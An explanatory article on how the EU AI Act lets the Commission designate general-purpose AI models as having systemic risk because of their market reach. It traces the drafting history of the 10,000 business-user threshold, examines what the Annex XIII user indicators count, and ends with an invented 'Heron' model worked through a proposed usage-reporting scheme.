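# Market reach as a ground for designating AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

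## What is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since. Much of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. A separate chapter deals with the large models on which many such products run, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. It places some of them in an upper tier, for models "with systemic risk".

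The upper tier exists because a few models might cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives examples such as models that could enable chemical or biological attacks or large cyberattacks, escape human control, or distort what people believe and how they behave. Most models enter the tier because they are among the most capable in the world, or because the Act presumes they are, based on the size of their training run. The Commission can also add a model by decision, which is known as designation. It must then consider the model's reach, among other factors. The Act does not define "reach", which could mean how many people and businesses have access to a model or how many of them use it.

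### The model and the chatbot

If a company trains a large language model and builds a chatbot on it, the language model is a general-purpose AI model, and the chatbot, with its interface, standing instructions and filters, is an AI system. Article 3 in the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as text, recommendations or decisions. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

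The European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cite a rule of thumb from the Act's preamble that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means by predicting parts of the data without human labels. A billion parameters is small by present standards, so the category includes far more than the few famous models.

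The company in the example is the provider of both the model and the system. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. This includes companies based outside the EU if they place the model on the EU market. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product generally has the duties for models as well as those for systems. The duties for systems include making sure a chatbot's users are told they are dealing with a machine, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Keeping technical documentation of how the language model was trained is a duty for models.

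Suppose a bank licenses the same language model to answer its customers' questions. The bank becomes the provider of its own AI system, and the company remains the provider of the model. Systemic-risk status applies only to models, so a chatbot with a hundred million users is never itself a "model with systemic risk", although its popularity may be a reason to examine the model it runs on.

### What the upper tier adds

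Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model for the authorities, give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information is exempt from the first two duties, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

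For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
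- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Designation would therefore require the provider of an openly released model to meet the documentation duties it had been exempt from, as well as the four duties above. Some of these are awkward for a model that anyone can download. People with their own copies can remove safeguards more easily, so the Commission expects that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before an open release.

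Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which has existed since 2025. A provider that does not follow the code, and has no harmonised European standard to follow instead, must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance for the Commission to assess.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. It can now also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company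 with a turnover above €500 million. The same ceiling applies to providers of other general-purpose AI models, but providers of models with systemic risk have more duties they can breach, and the additional duties are the more expensive ones.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among many other changes, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They did not change the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and of systemic risk, the rules for classifying a model as having systemic risk, or the duties that follow from that classification.

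### Two routes into the tier

Article 51(1) contains two alternative conditions, and a model that meets either one belongs in the upper tier.

Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. This standard has no fixed test score and rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a model can meet the definition one year and fall short the next without changing.

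General capability is difficult to compare across models, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The count is cumulative and, under recital 111, includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. The Commission put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros, relying on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

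Recital 111 treats training computation as one of several relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. Better algorithms can achieve the same capabilities with less computation, so Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, the computation threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

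Point (b) of Article 51(1) instead requires a decision by the Commission, which may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that the Act set up. The Commission must find, having regard to the seven criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)".

| Point | What the Commission must consider | Detail given in the annex |
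|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | Tokens (words or pieces of words) as one possible measure |
| (c) | Computation used for training | Floating-point operations, or other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy |
| (d) | Types of input and output | Text to text, text to image or a mixture; the state of the art for each type; special inputs and outputs such as biological sequences |
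| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability, access to tools |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach | A presumption applies once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU have access to the model |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | No threshold |

The first three criteria describe the model's size and what went into making it. Points (d) and (e) concern what it can take in, produce and do. Only (f) and (g) concern the people and firms that have it, and exactly what they count is less obvious than it looks. The annex gives no weights for the seven criteria and no formula for combining them. Under recital 111, designation should rest on an "overall assessment". The Commission can also amend the list by delegated act.

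Point (f) and the compute threshold are easy to confuse because both use a number to trigger a presumption. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which is enough to put it in the upper tier. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, but this satisfies only one of seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

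### Which models the routes catch

A frontier model, one that matches the best models in existence, enters the tier because of its capabilities, and it will usually have crossed the compute threshold as well. It would be in the tier even if its provider had placed it on the EU market for only a few dozen customers.

The presumption continues to apply to an older model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, even if its capabilities have fallen well behind those of the most advanced models, because its training total cannot shrink. The Commission states that it may, at the provider's request, set the presumption aside for a model that is not among the most advanced. The wording of Article 52(2) is somewhat more demanding, since it requires the provider to give substantiated arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If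 the Commission rejects those arguments, the model stays in the tier, and here too nobody needs to show that it is widely used.

Market reach matters as a ground for designating models that are widely used but are neither at the frontier nor above the threshold. An example would be a compact language model, clearly weaker than the best models, that needs so little computing power that it can run inside an email program or on a phone, and that tens of millions of Europeans therefore use every day. It does not have high-impact capabilities and is not presumed to have them, so it could be classified as a model with systemic risk only through designation under Article 51(1)(b). The strongest points in favour of designating it would be (f) and (g) of Annex XIII.

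Low training compute alone does not put a model in that group. If a provider matched the best models using fewer than 10^25 operations, its model would still have high-impact capabilities and would qualify as a model with systemic risk on that basis. The hard case is a model that lacks high-impact capabilities and also falls below the compute threshold.

The Commission says it may designate models below the threshold by applying the Annex XIII criteria. Its questions and answers add that a model can present systemic risks even if it is not among the most advanced, "for example through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps.) The document does not explain how reach would produce such a risk, and it is not law.

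### Where the word "reach" appears

The law mentions reach in four places, including the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). There, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact may be due to the models' reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the businesses and products that depend on it. Reach is therefore a source of market impact in this definition, and high-impact capabilities appear to come first. The definition does not specify whether reach means availability or use.

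The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, mention reach twice more. Recitals explain what the legislators meant and help courts interpret the articles, but they cannot override them. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as growing with a model's capabilities and reach, again without specifying whether reach means availability or use. Recital 111 provides that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Taken alone, that "or" would make reach a sufficient ground. But the same sentence opens with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so it is hard to see how a model without such capabilities could present them.

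The last mention is in Annex XIII(f), which lists reach as one of seven criteria. The presumption attached to it depends on whether the model is available to business users, even if they don't use it.

Article 51, which sets out when a model is classified as having systemic risk, does not contain the word "reach". Point (b) refers to "an impact equivalent" to what is set out in point (a), but point (a) uses "impact" only in the phrase "high impact capabilities" and does not describe a separate impact on the market.

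## How did user numbers get into the AI Act?

The phrase "an impact equivalent" in Article 51 made more sense in the draft Act of late November 2023. That draft had a separate ground for a model with "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", and the designation clause referred back to it. About a week later, the draft no longer included that ground, but the designation clause still had the word "impact". User numbers had entered the negotiations only in October 2023, as a test for widely used AI systems rather than for models.

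### Two positions without a user threshold

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. Each settled its own position before negotiating with the other and the Commission in meetings known as trilogues.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a few days after the launch of ChatGPT. Under its Article 4b, providers of general-purpose AI systems would have had obligations if their systems might be used in high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers could have avoided these obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their use policies. The number of users made no difference, although ChatGPT had more than 100 million by January 2023.

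Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Article 28b of that text applied to foundation models, a term then used for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to involve independent experts and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models would have had further transparency duties. The general duties applied to every provider of a foundation model, regardless of how widely the model was used.

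### The tier for systems "used at scale"

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated on behalf of the governments. On 17 October it sent the member states' ambassadors a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which set out a possible compromise in three parts:

- Providers of all foundation models would document and evaluate them and give information to the firms building on them.
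- Providers of "very capable" foundation models, identified mainly by training compute, would also submit to regular testing by outside experts, assess and mitigate risks, and undergo compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers.
- Providers of general-purpose AI systems "used at scale" in the EU would owe the outside testing and the risk assessment and mitigation, whether or not the underlying model was very capable.

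The presidency justified the separate tier by saying that such systems "may bring about higher risks due to their wide adoption". A popular chatbot running on a mediocre model could therefore have been subject to nearly the same additional duties as a frontier model. These duties would have fallen on the chatbot's provider, which was not necessarily the company that had trained the model.

The threshold was 10,000 registered business users, by which the presidency meant developers, or 45 million registered end-users, "as appropriate". Both figures were in square brackets, which mark wording that is still open in EU drafts. Either number could be enough, and "as appropriate" suggests that the presidency had different kinds of product in mind, perhaps developer services for the first figure and consumer chatbots for the second.

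The presidency considered users easy to count for systems offered through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the provider. It conceded that a method still had to be developed for systems distributed as a software library. Secondary legislation would later have set out how to count. A provider whose system exceeded the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that the system did not pose the risks associated with wide adoption. The duties might also extend to a system below the threshold if its risks could not be dealt with adequately at the level of the model.

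In the same note, the presidency also suggested measuring a foundation model's spread by the number of high-risk AI applications developers had built on it, alongside its training compute. Providers would have named the underlying model when they registered those applications. This would have measured actual use in sensitive fields, which a count of accounts cannot do, but it was not among the designation criteria in the November draft or any later version.

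The presidency described the October ideas as "potential landing zones" and attached no draft articles. The European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, and the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic nevertheless responded to the third tier in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They described it as a tier for widespread systems, defined by numbers of registered business or retail users. They objected to specific metrics in general as neither practicable nor flexible, but their detailed criticism was of the compute threshold. They wanted the stricter duties to depend on whether a model was open or closed.

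A lobbying paper by Google (2023) also discussed requirements for "general purpose AI systems at scale". The company wanted the Act to address new risks from new capabilities of foundation models, and to leave the question of which models were in scope to voluntary codes or similar forums. Popularity is a poor criterion under that approach, because a system can gain millions of users without gaining any new capability.

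Parliament's side also talked mainly about capability. Dragoş Tudorache, one of its lead negotiators, told Euronews (2023) that any definition would cover models such as ChatGPT "because it is at the top of the food chain" in terms of power. He did not mention ChatGPT's large number of users, which he could equally have given as a reason.

### November: the test moves from systems to models

By two accounts, the talks then stalled over the more basic question of whether models should have binding rules at all. France, Germany and Italy opposed the presidency's tiers and wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with no European sanctions at first, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators could accept a code only alongside binding rules for models that posed systemic risks. A meeting on 27 November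 ended without progress. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, described the three governments' position as "mandatory self-regulation" and reported that the Commission and the presidency each favoured two tiers. Neither account describes a dispute over how to count users.

On 28 November, the presidency circulated draft articles in another note, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The draft no longer had a separate tier for systems, and reach now applied to models. The remaining rules for general-purpose AI systems mostly concerned high-risk uses, much as in the Council's 2022 position.

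Article A(1) of this draft listed three grounds for classifying a model as having systemic risk. Point (a) covered high-impact capabilities, which the draft presumed a model had if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the threshold in the final Act. Point (b) covered a significant impact on the internal market due to reach, presumed once the provider had made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (c) allowed the planned AI Office to add a model with "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)", where "capabilities" matched point (a) and "impact" matched point (b).

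The three grounds were alternatives. Article B(1) required a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model met point (a) or point (b), and the presidency told the ambassadors that the text used two quantitative thresholds, one for compute and one for business users. Under this draft, a model far below the frontier could have entered the upper tier if enough businesses had access to it. In October the test had been whether systems were "used at scale", but the November presumption depended on how many registered businesses could obtain the model, whether or not they used it.

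But the definitions in the same draft already conflicted with treating reach as a separate ground. They described a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, and they tied systemic risk itself to those capabilities, as the Act still does. Article B(2) let a provider argue that its model exceptionally presented no systemic risks even though it met point (a) or (b). The provider of a weak but popular model could have relied on the definitions to make that argument.

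### December and January: reach becomes a criterion

The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023. A draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), no longer included market reach as a ground for designation or the paragraph containing its presumption. Models could still enter the systemic-risk tier through high-impact capabilities or a decision by the AI Office. Reach now appeared in two other places in the draft.

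Reach appeared in two places. The definition of systemic risk required a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant market impact due to reach "and with" actual or foreseeable negative effects, so reach was required in addition to capability and harm. Reach also appeared in an annex of criteria for designation. In the November draft, this annex had listed only a model's parameters or data, its training cost and its benchmark performance. It now also listed a high impact on the internal market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 business users, and a last entry that read "registered end-users". The presumption came after an opening square bracket that had no closing bracket.

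Other signs of hurried editing matter more for interpretation. The draft still let the AI Office designate a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of "points a) and b)", although the old point (b) was gone and the new one was the designation clause itself. It also still required notification from providers whose models met "(a) or (b)", which made little sense when (b) was a decision by the authority.

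Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours of the trilogue. A Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) described the result on 7 December: models trained with more than 10^25 operations would be classified automatically, and a new annex would list criteria, including the number of business users, for decisions by the AI Office. The deal lowered the compute threshold tenfold, and reach no longer triggered classification automatically. The presidency later explained only that 10^25 lay between the higher figure in the Council's mandate and the lower one that Parliament had first wanted, and did not link the threshold to the change on reach.

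The presidency gave that explanation in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), when it sent the agreed text to the ambassadors on 26 January 2024. By then, drafters had corrected the main articles. The Commission, which had replaced the AI Office as the designating authority, could designate a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of "point (a)", and providers had to notify only under point (a). The annex still referred to "points (a) and (b)", and the error remained in the version that the ambassadors endorsed on 2 February (*Annex IXc*, 2024). The final Act refers only to point (a).

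| Draft | Role of reach | Business users | End-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Separate tier for AI systems | 10,000, in brackets | 45 million, in brackets |
| 28 November 2023 | Separate ground for classifying models | 10,000 | Not mentioned |
| 6 December 2023 | Part of the definition of systemic risk, and a criterion for designation | 10,000, in brackets | Listed without a number |
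| 26 January 2024 | Criterion for designation | 10,000 | Listed without a number |

The threshold of 45 million end-users thus disappeared together with the tier for systems. End-users returned in December as a factor for the authority to consider, but without a threshold. None of these drafts came with an explanation. The move from systems to models may explain the missing threshold, since developers register with a model's provider to build on the model, while members of the public usually register for a chatbot or another product. It would not explain the decision to list registered end-users again.

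The definition of systemic risk changed once more before the Act became law. The word "or" replaced "and with", so market impact could now come from either reach or harm, rather than requiring both. The definition still tied systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

### Where the figures came from

Both October figures match those in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU had adopted the year before to regulate the most powerful digital platforms. The DMA presumes that a platform service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly active end-users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users for very large online platforms and search engines, but none for business users.

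The match was not exact, because the DMA requires both numbers, while the October proposal would have required only one. The DMA also counts active users, whereas the AI Act drafts counted registered users.

The presidency of the Council of the European Union never stated where it had found its figures. Its October note cited the DSA, but as the model for a scheme of vetted outside testers. Kutterer observed in January 2024 that the political agreement drew on elements of the DSA and the DMA, and compared the provider's right to contest classification with a similar right in the DMA, but did not trace the figure of 10,000 to either law. The borrowing is therefore inferred from matching numbers. The inference is strong because the same pair of figures is unlikely to have come up twice by chance, and because the November draft's phrase "business users established in the Union" is also the DMA's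 wording.

If the inference is right, the 10,000 figure was designed to identify platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The presidency offered no separate argument that a general-purpose AI model becomes more dangerous at around 10,000 business users.

### Rejected, or left to the Commission?

In autumn 2023 the legislators had two proposals that would have imposed additional duties based on wide reach alone. The October proposal covered systems, and the November proposal covered models. The legislators enacted neither, so user numbers alone do not even require a provider to notify the Commission.

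It is harder to tell what the legislators thought the Commission could do with market reach. They may have rejected it as a sufficient ground for designation, since they removed text that made it one. In January 2024 the presidency told the ambassadors that classification "will initially depend on the capability", and presented both the compute threshold and designation by the Commission as ways of applying that principle.

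The other inference is that legislators removed the automatic effect of reach and let the Commission judge how much it should count. They moved the presumption at 10,000 business users almost word for word from the article to the annex, added end-users there, and kept "impact" as an alternative to "capabilities" in the designation clause. They had little need for a presumption about market impact if they wanted reach to count only alongside frontier capabilities. The Commission later wrote similarly in its questions and answers, as reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), that models may pose systemic risks because they are very capable or because they have a significant market impact "for other reasons". But this is the Commission's own account of a power it holds, so it is weak evidence of what the Council and Parliament intended.

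The drafts fit the second inference slightly better, because so much of the deleted ground reappeared in the annex. But the best textual support for that inference is the word "impact", which remains in a clause whose cross-references the drafters plainly failed to update in December. They may have kept the word on purpose or overlooked it. In either case, a court would start from the enacted wording.

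## What do the business-user and end-user indicators measure?

Annex XIII contains two indicators of how far a model has spread. Point (f) concerns business users and sets a presumption of market impact at 10,000 of them. Point (g) concerns end-users. The Act does not define either kind of user, or registration, so what the indicators count depends on the annex's brief wording (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

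Point (f) counts businesses that have access to a model, and point (g) counts registered end-users. Neither measures how much anyone uses the model, so both can be high for a model that hardly anyone uses and close to zero for one that millions of people use every day.

### Point (f), phrase by phrase

"Made available to" refers to access. Article 3(10) of the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. A business that opened an account two years ago and never sent the model a request therefore counts as much as one whose whole product runs on the model. The Act also sets no period within which the 10,000 business users must be counted. Read literally, the count can only go up, and the presumption would still apply to a model that most of its customers have abandoned. The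 model also doesn't have to be made available by any particular party. Usually the provider does this, but a cloud company that resells access does too.

"Registered" most likely means having an account rather than being listed in a commercial register, because point (g) uses the same word for end-users, and most private individuals are not in any such register. It is less clear what a business must have registered for. An account with a provider normally gives access to all of the provider's models. If 40,000 European firms have accounts on a provider's developer platform, every model there has arguably been available to 40,000 registered business users. A new model would then meet the threshold on the day of its release. The Commission could avoid this by counting only businesses that had signed up for the particular model or switched it on. That would be the more sensible reading, but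 the text does not require it.

"Business users" could mean only developers who build products on a model, or any business that uses one. The Council presidency used the term for developers in October 2023, and a fault in a model would spread through the firms that build on it. But the enacted text doesn't limit the term to developers, and in ordinary language a law firm whose staff ask a chatbot to summarise contracts is a business user too. It is also unclear whether the Commission would count companies or log-ins. A bank with 3,000 employee accounts is one business user if it counts companies, and 3,000 if it counts log-ins. Counting companies fits the rest of the phrase better, because "established" can describe a company or a self-employed person but would hardly be used of an employee.

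"Established in the Union" refers to where the business is located, not where its customers are. A Portuguese company counts as a business user even if all its customers live in Brazil, while a Californian company that builds the model into an app for ten million Europeans counts only if it registered through a European subsidiary.

The presumption in point (f) covers only a high impact on the internal market, not systemic risk. It means the Commission does not have to prove market impact in another way, such as by studying how many firms depend on the model. Article 52 sets out how a provider can contest a classification based on the compute presumption, but the annex has no equivalent for point (f). A provider could probably still argue that most of its 10,000 accounts are dormant, since nothing in the annex makes the presumption conclusive. The Commission can also use other evidence to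 find that a model with fewer business users has a high impact. For example, a model with only 300 business customers could matter a great deal if those customers supplied the software for most European hospitals.

### How low is 10,000?

Ten thousand businesses are a very small part of the EU economy. The EU had 33.1 million active enterprises in 2023, according to the *Structural business statistics overview* (2025) from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, but many of these consist of one person and may have no interest in AI. The population for Eurostat's yearly survey of business technology is a better basis for comparison. It contains about 1.53 million enterprises with at least ten people, of which about 3% are large, meaning that at least 250 people work there (Eurostat, 2025). Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports the shares that used AI in 2025. The numbers of AI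 users in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying these shares by the numbers of enterprises.

| Group of EU enterprises | Approximate number | 10,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All enterprises | 33.1 million | 0.03% |
| At least 10 people | 1.53 million | 0.7% |
| At least 10 people, using any AI (20%) | 306,000 | 3% |
| At least 10 people, using AI to generate written or spoken language (9%) | 138,000 | 7% |
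| At least 250 people, using any AI (55%) | 25,000 | 40% |

The 2025 shares are already out of date. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year. If the EU as a whole gained 11 points, as Germany did, about 474,000 enterprises with at least ten people would now use AI, and 10,000 would be 2% of them. Very small firms can register too, so the number of AI-using firms that could register is larger still.

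These percentages describe businesses that use AI of any kind, and no single model serves them all. But point (f) requires only that businesses have access to a model, so a provider with a moderately successful developer platform could pass 10,000 business users without being well known. The threshold therefore barely distinguishes the most widespread models from the rest. The figure probably comes from the Digital Markets Act, under which a platform must also have 45 million end-users before the presumption applies.

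### End-users of what?

Point (g) sets no threshold, period or territorial limit, so read literally it covers every account that anyone in the world has ever opened. The definition of systemic risk refers to the Union market, so the Commission would presumably ask for European figures. It would still have to decide how many end-users are a lot, because the annex does not specify whether one million registered end-users should weigh heavily or only 45 million. According to Eurostat, 35% of people in the EU who had recently been online used generative AI tools in 2025. That is on the order of 100 million people, and one popular product could account for tens of millions of them.

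A more basic difficulty is that members of the public do not register with models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" was often ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including the interface through which inputs and outputs pass. On that definition, people sign up for a system because it includes the interface they use. The number of end-users registered with a model would always be zero, which cannot be what the legislators meant.

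Point (g) only works if it covers people registered with the systems that run the model. The third draft of the Code of Practice included them explicitly in its list of possible sources of systemic risk, which referred to end-users "using an AI system in which the model is integrated" (quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's science service by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The annex has no such wording, so it remains open whether the Commission should count only users of the provider's own chatbot or also users of other companies' products, whom the provider often cannot count.

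### Five ways of distributing a model

The indicators capture much more of a model's spread under some forms of distribution than under others.

Point (f) works best for access through a provider's own API. Developers need an account and usually pay, so the provider knows who they are and where they are based. However, the count includes dormant accounts and leaves out people who use the model through another business's account. An accounting-software company that builds the model into a product with 300,000 clients counts as one business user. The clients might count under point (g), but only if the Commission counts registrations for the accounting product.

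Many businesses instead obtain models from a cloud marketplace. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude, and the hosting company Replicate offers Meta's Llama models, as Röttger and colleagues describe. These customers have registered with the marketplace, so none of them would count if point (f) required registration with the model's own provider. If any registration were enough, every European business with a marketplace account would count for every model in the catalogue. The number of customers that have enabled a particular model is more informative than either count, but it may be available only to the marketplace. Point (g) again leaves out the people who use these customers' products, unless it also covers registrations with the customers.

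Point (g) applies most obviously to consumer chatbots, whose operators can easily count accounts. The number of accounts leaves out people who use a chatbot without logging in and includes people who signed up once and never came back. It also doesn't show which model each person used. A chatbot may run several models at once and replace them every few months, so the Commission would have to decide whether to count an old model's users toward its replacement. Point (f) counts business subscriptions but not employees who use private accounts at work. Eurostat found that 16% of recent internet users in the EU used generative AI for professional purposes in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many did so through an employer's subscription.

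The owner of a phone or computer with an assistant built into its operating system may never register for the model. Most owners have an account with the system's maker, but if the Commission counts those accounts, it includes many people who have never opened the assistant. If it leaves them out, the number of registered end-users may be zero. If the maker licensed the model from another company, that company has one business user, or none under point (f) if the maker is established in the United States. A compact model on tens of millions of European phones could therefore have no registered business users and no registered end-users. If the maker also let app developers call the built-in model, the EU developers registered with the maker might count as business users, which would sharply increase the figure under point (f).

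The indicators are hardest to apply to models with downloadable weights, the files that contain a model's trained parameters. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, often without an account, so it is available to every business in the EU but may have no registered users. Some providers require people to accept a licence first, which produces a list of names, but the list can miss users because one download can serve a whole company and people can pass copies on. The indicators count these users only when they access the model through a hosted service with accounts.

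A provider can also reduce the number of people who register by letting them use its chatbot without logging in, even if this makes the chatbot more popular.

### Counting people who use the model

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study by Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy, Debora Nozza and Joaquin Vanschoren on 10 October 2025. They wrote it as members of a pool of 15 outside experts that the centre managed with the AI Office. The study presents their own views, not the Commission's position.

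The paper defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers who send requests through an API, but not people who read an article that a model wrote or receive an automated decision based on a model's analysis. The paper excludes this indirect exposure because counting it would put practically every internet user within reach of the major models, and the measure would no longer distinguish between those models.

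Because of this exclusion, if a bank employee uses a model to assess a loan application, the employee counts and the applicant doesn't, although the applicant has more to lose. The paper also sets aside a different idea of reach, based on whether a model operates in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance, which resembles the presidency's abandoned proposal to count high-risk applications. And because the paper assumes that nobody can take the content of conversations into account, a person who asks for a recipe counts as much as one who asks about chemotherapy.

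They focus on use because they argue that the Act ties reach most directly to usage when it refers to business users and end-users. This is doubtful for point (f), which depends on availability. Their definition suits the harm they have in mind, biased or misleading answers that add up across millions of users, since an unused account cannot contribute to it. But their figure cannot replace the count of 10,000 business users, because it does not separate businesses from individuals or depend on where a business is established. The Commission could use it as additional evidence of reach.

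The basic unit is a user who makes more than N requests to a specific model within a period T. The authors leave N open. They want it to be higher than one, so that a single try does not count, but low enough to include casual users. For T they recommend a month. Whoever offers the model would report up to three separate figures, restricted to the EU:

- registered users of a chatbot or other user interface who sent more than N requests;
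- for interfaces that people can use without registering, internet protocol (IP) addresses that sent more than N requests;
- users who made more than N requests through an API.

IP addresses identify internet connections, so they are a less exact measure of people. One person may appear under several addresses, such as one at home and another on a phone. For APIs, the paper prefers counting users rather than access keys, because one user can create many keys and a key is not tied to a particular model. It also rejects counting requests, because a single user can send many.

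The API figure can understate reach because it may count an app with a million users as one user. To correct this, the authors would have the app's operator report its own users. They use "model provider" for any person or organisation that makes a model available for people to interact with, whether or not it developed the model. This is much broader than the Act's definition of a model provider and includes cloud companies, app makers and employers that run a model for their staff. The scheme excludes people who run a model at home only for themselves, because the authors do not expect them to affect totals in the millions.

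Every month, each of these organisations would send the enforcement authority a file with one line per model. The authority would then add up each model's figures across all the files.

The scheme has two thresholds. The first is for reporting: an organisation would have to report only if enough people used any of the general-purpose AI models it offered. The paper puts a plausible reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of organisations. This threshold counts users instead of staff or revenue because a small company can serve a very large public. The second threshold, called the trigger, applies to one model's total users across all organisations and would probably lie in the millions. Above it, the authority would treat reach as a relevant factor in assessing systemic risk, but would not automatically designate the model.

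These are rough expectations. The paper notes that there is very little public information on how many people use a given model, and even less for the EU alone. It therefore suggests that reporting begin several months before the authority sets the exact thresholds.

### An invented model

Suppose a company has developed a compact language model called Heron. It runs a Heron chatbot, sells access through an API and has published the weights. A cloud company also hosts Heron. A travel app uses the developer's API, and an office-software company uses the cloud company's. The authority sets N at three requests and the reporting threshold at 5,000 users. In one month it receives these figures for the EU:

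| Who reports | What they count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Registered chatbot users | 1,800,000 |
| Heron's developer | IP addresses of unregistered chatbot users | 400,000 |
| Heron's developer | API users | 12,000 |
| Cloud company | API users | 6,000 |
| Travel app | Registered users | 900,000 |
| Office-software company | Registered users | 700,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,818,000** |

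Without the last two reports, the 1.6 million people who use Heron through the travel app and the office software would appear as two API users.

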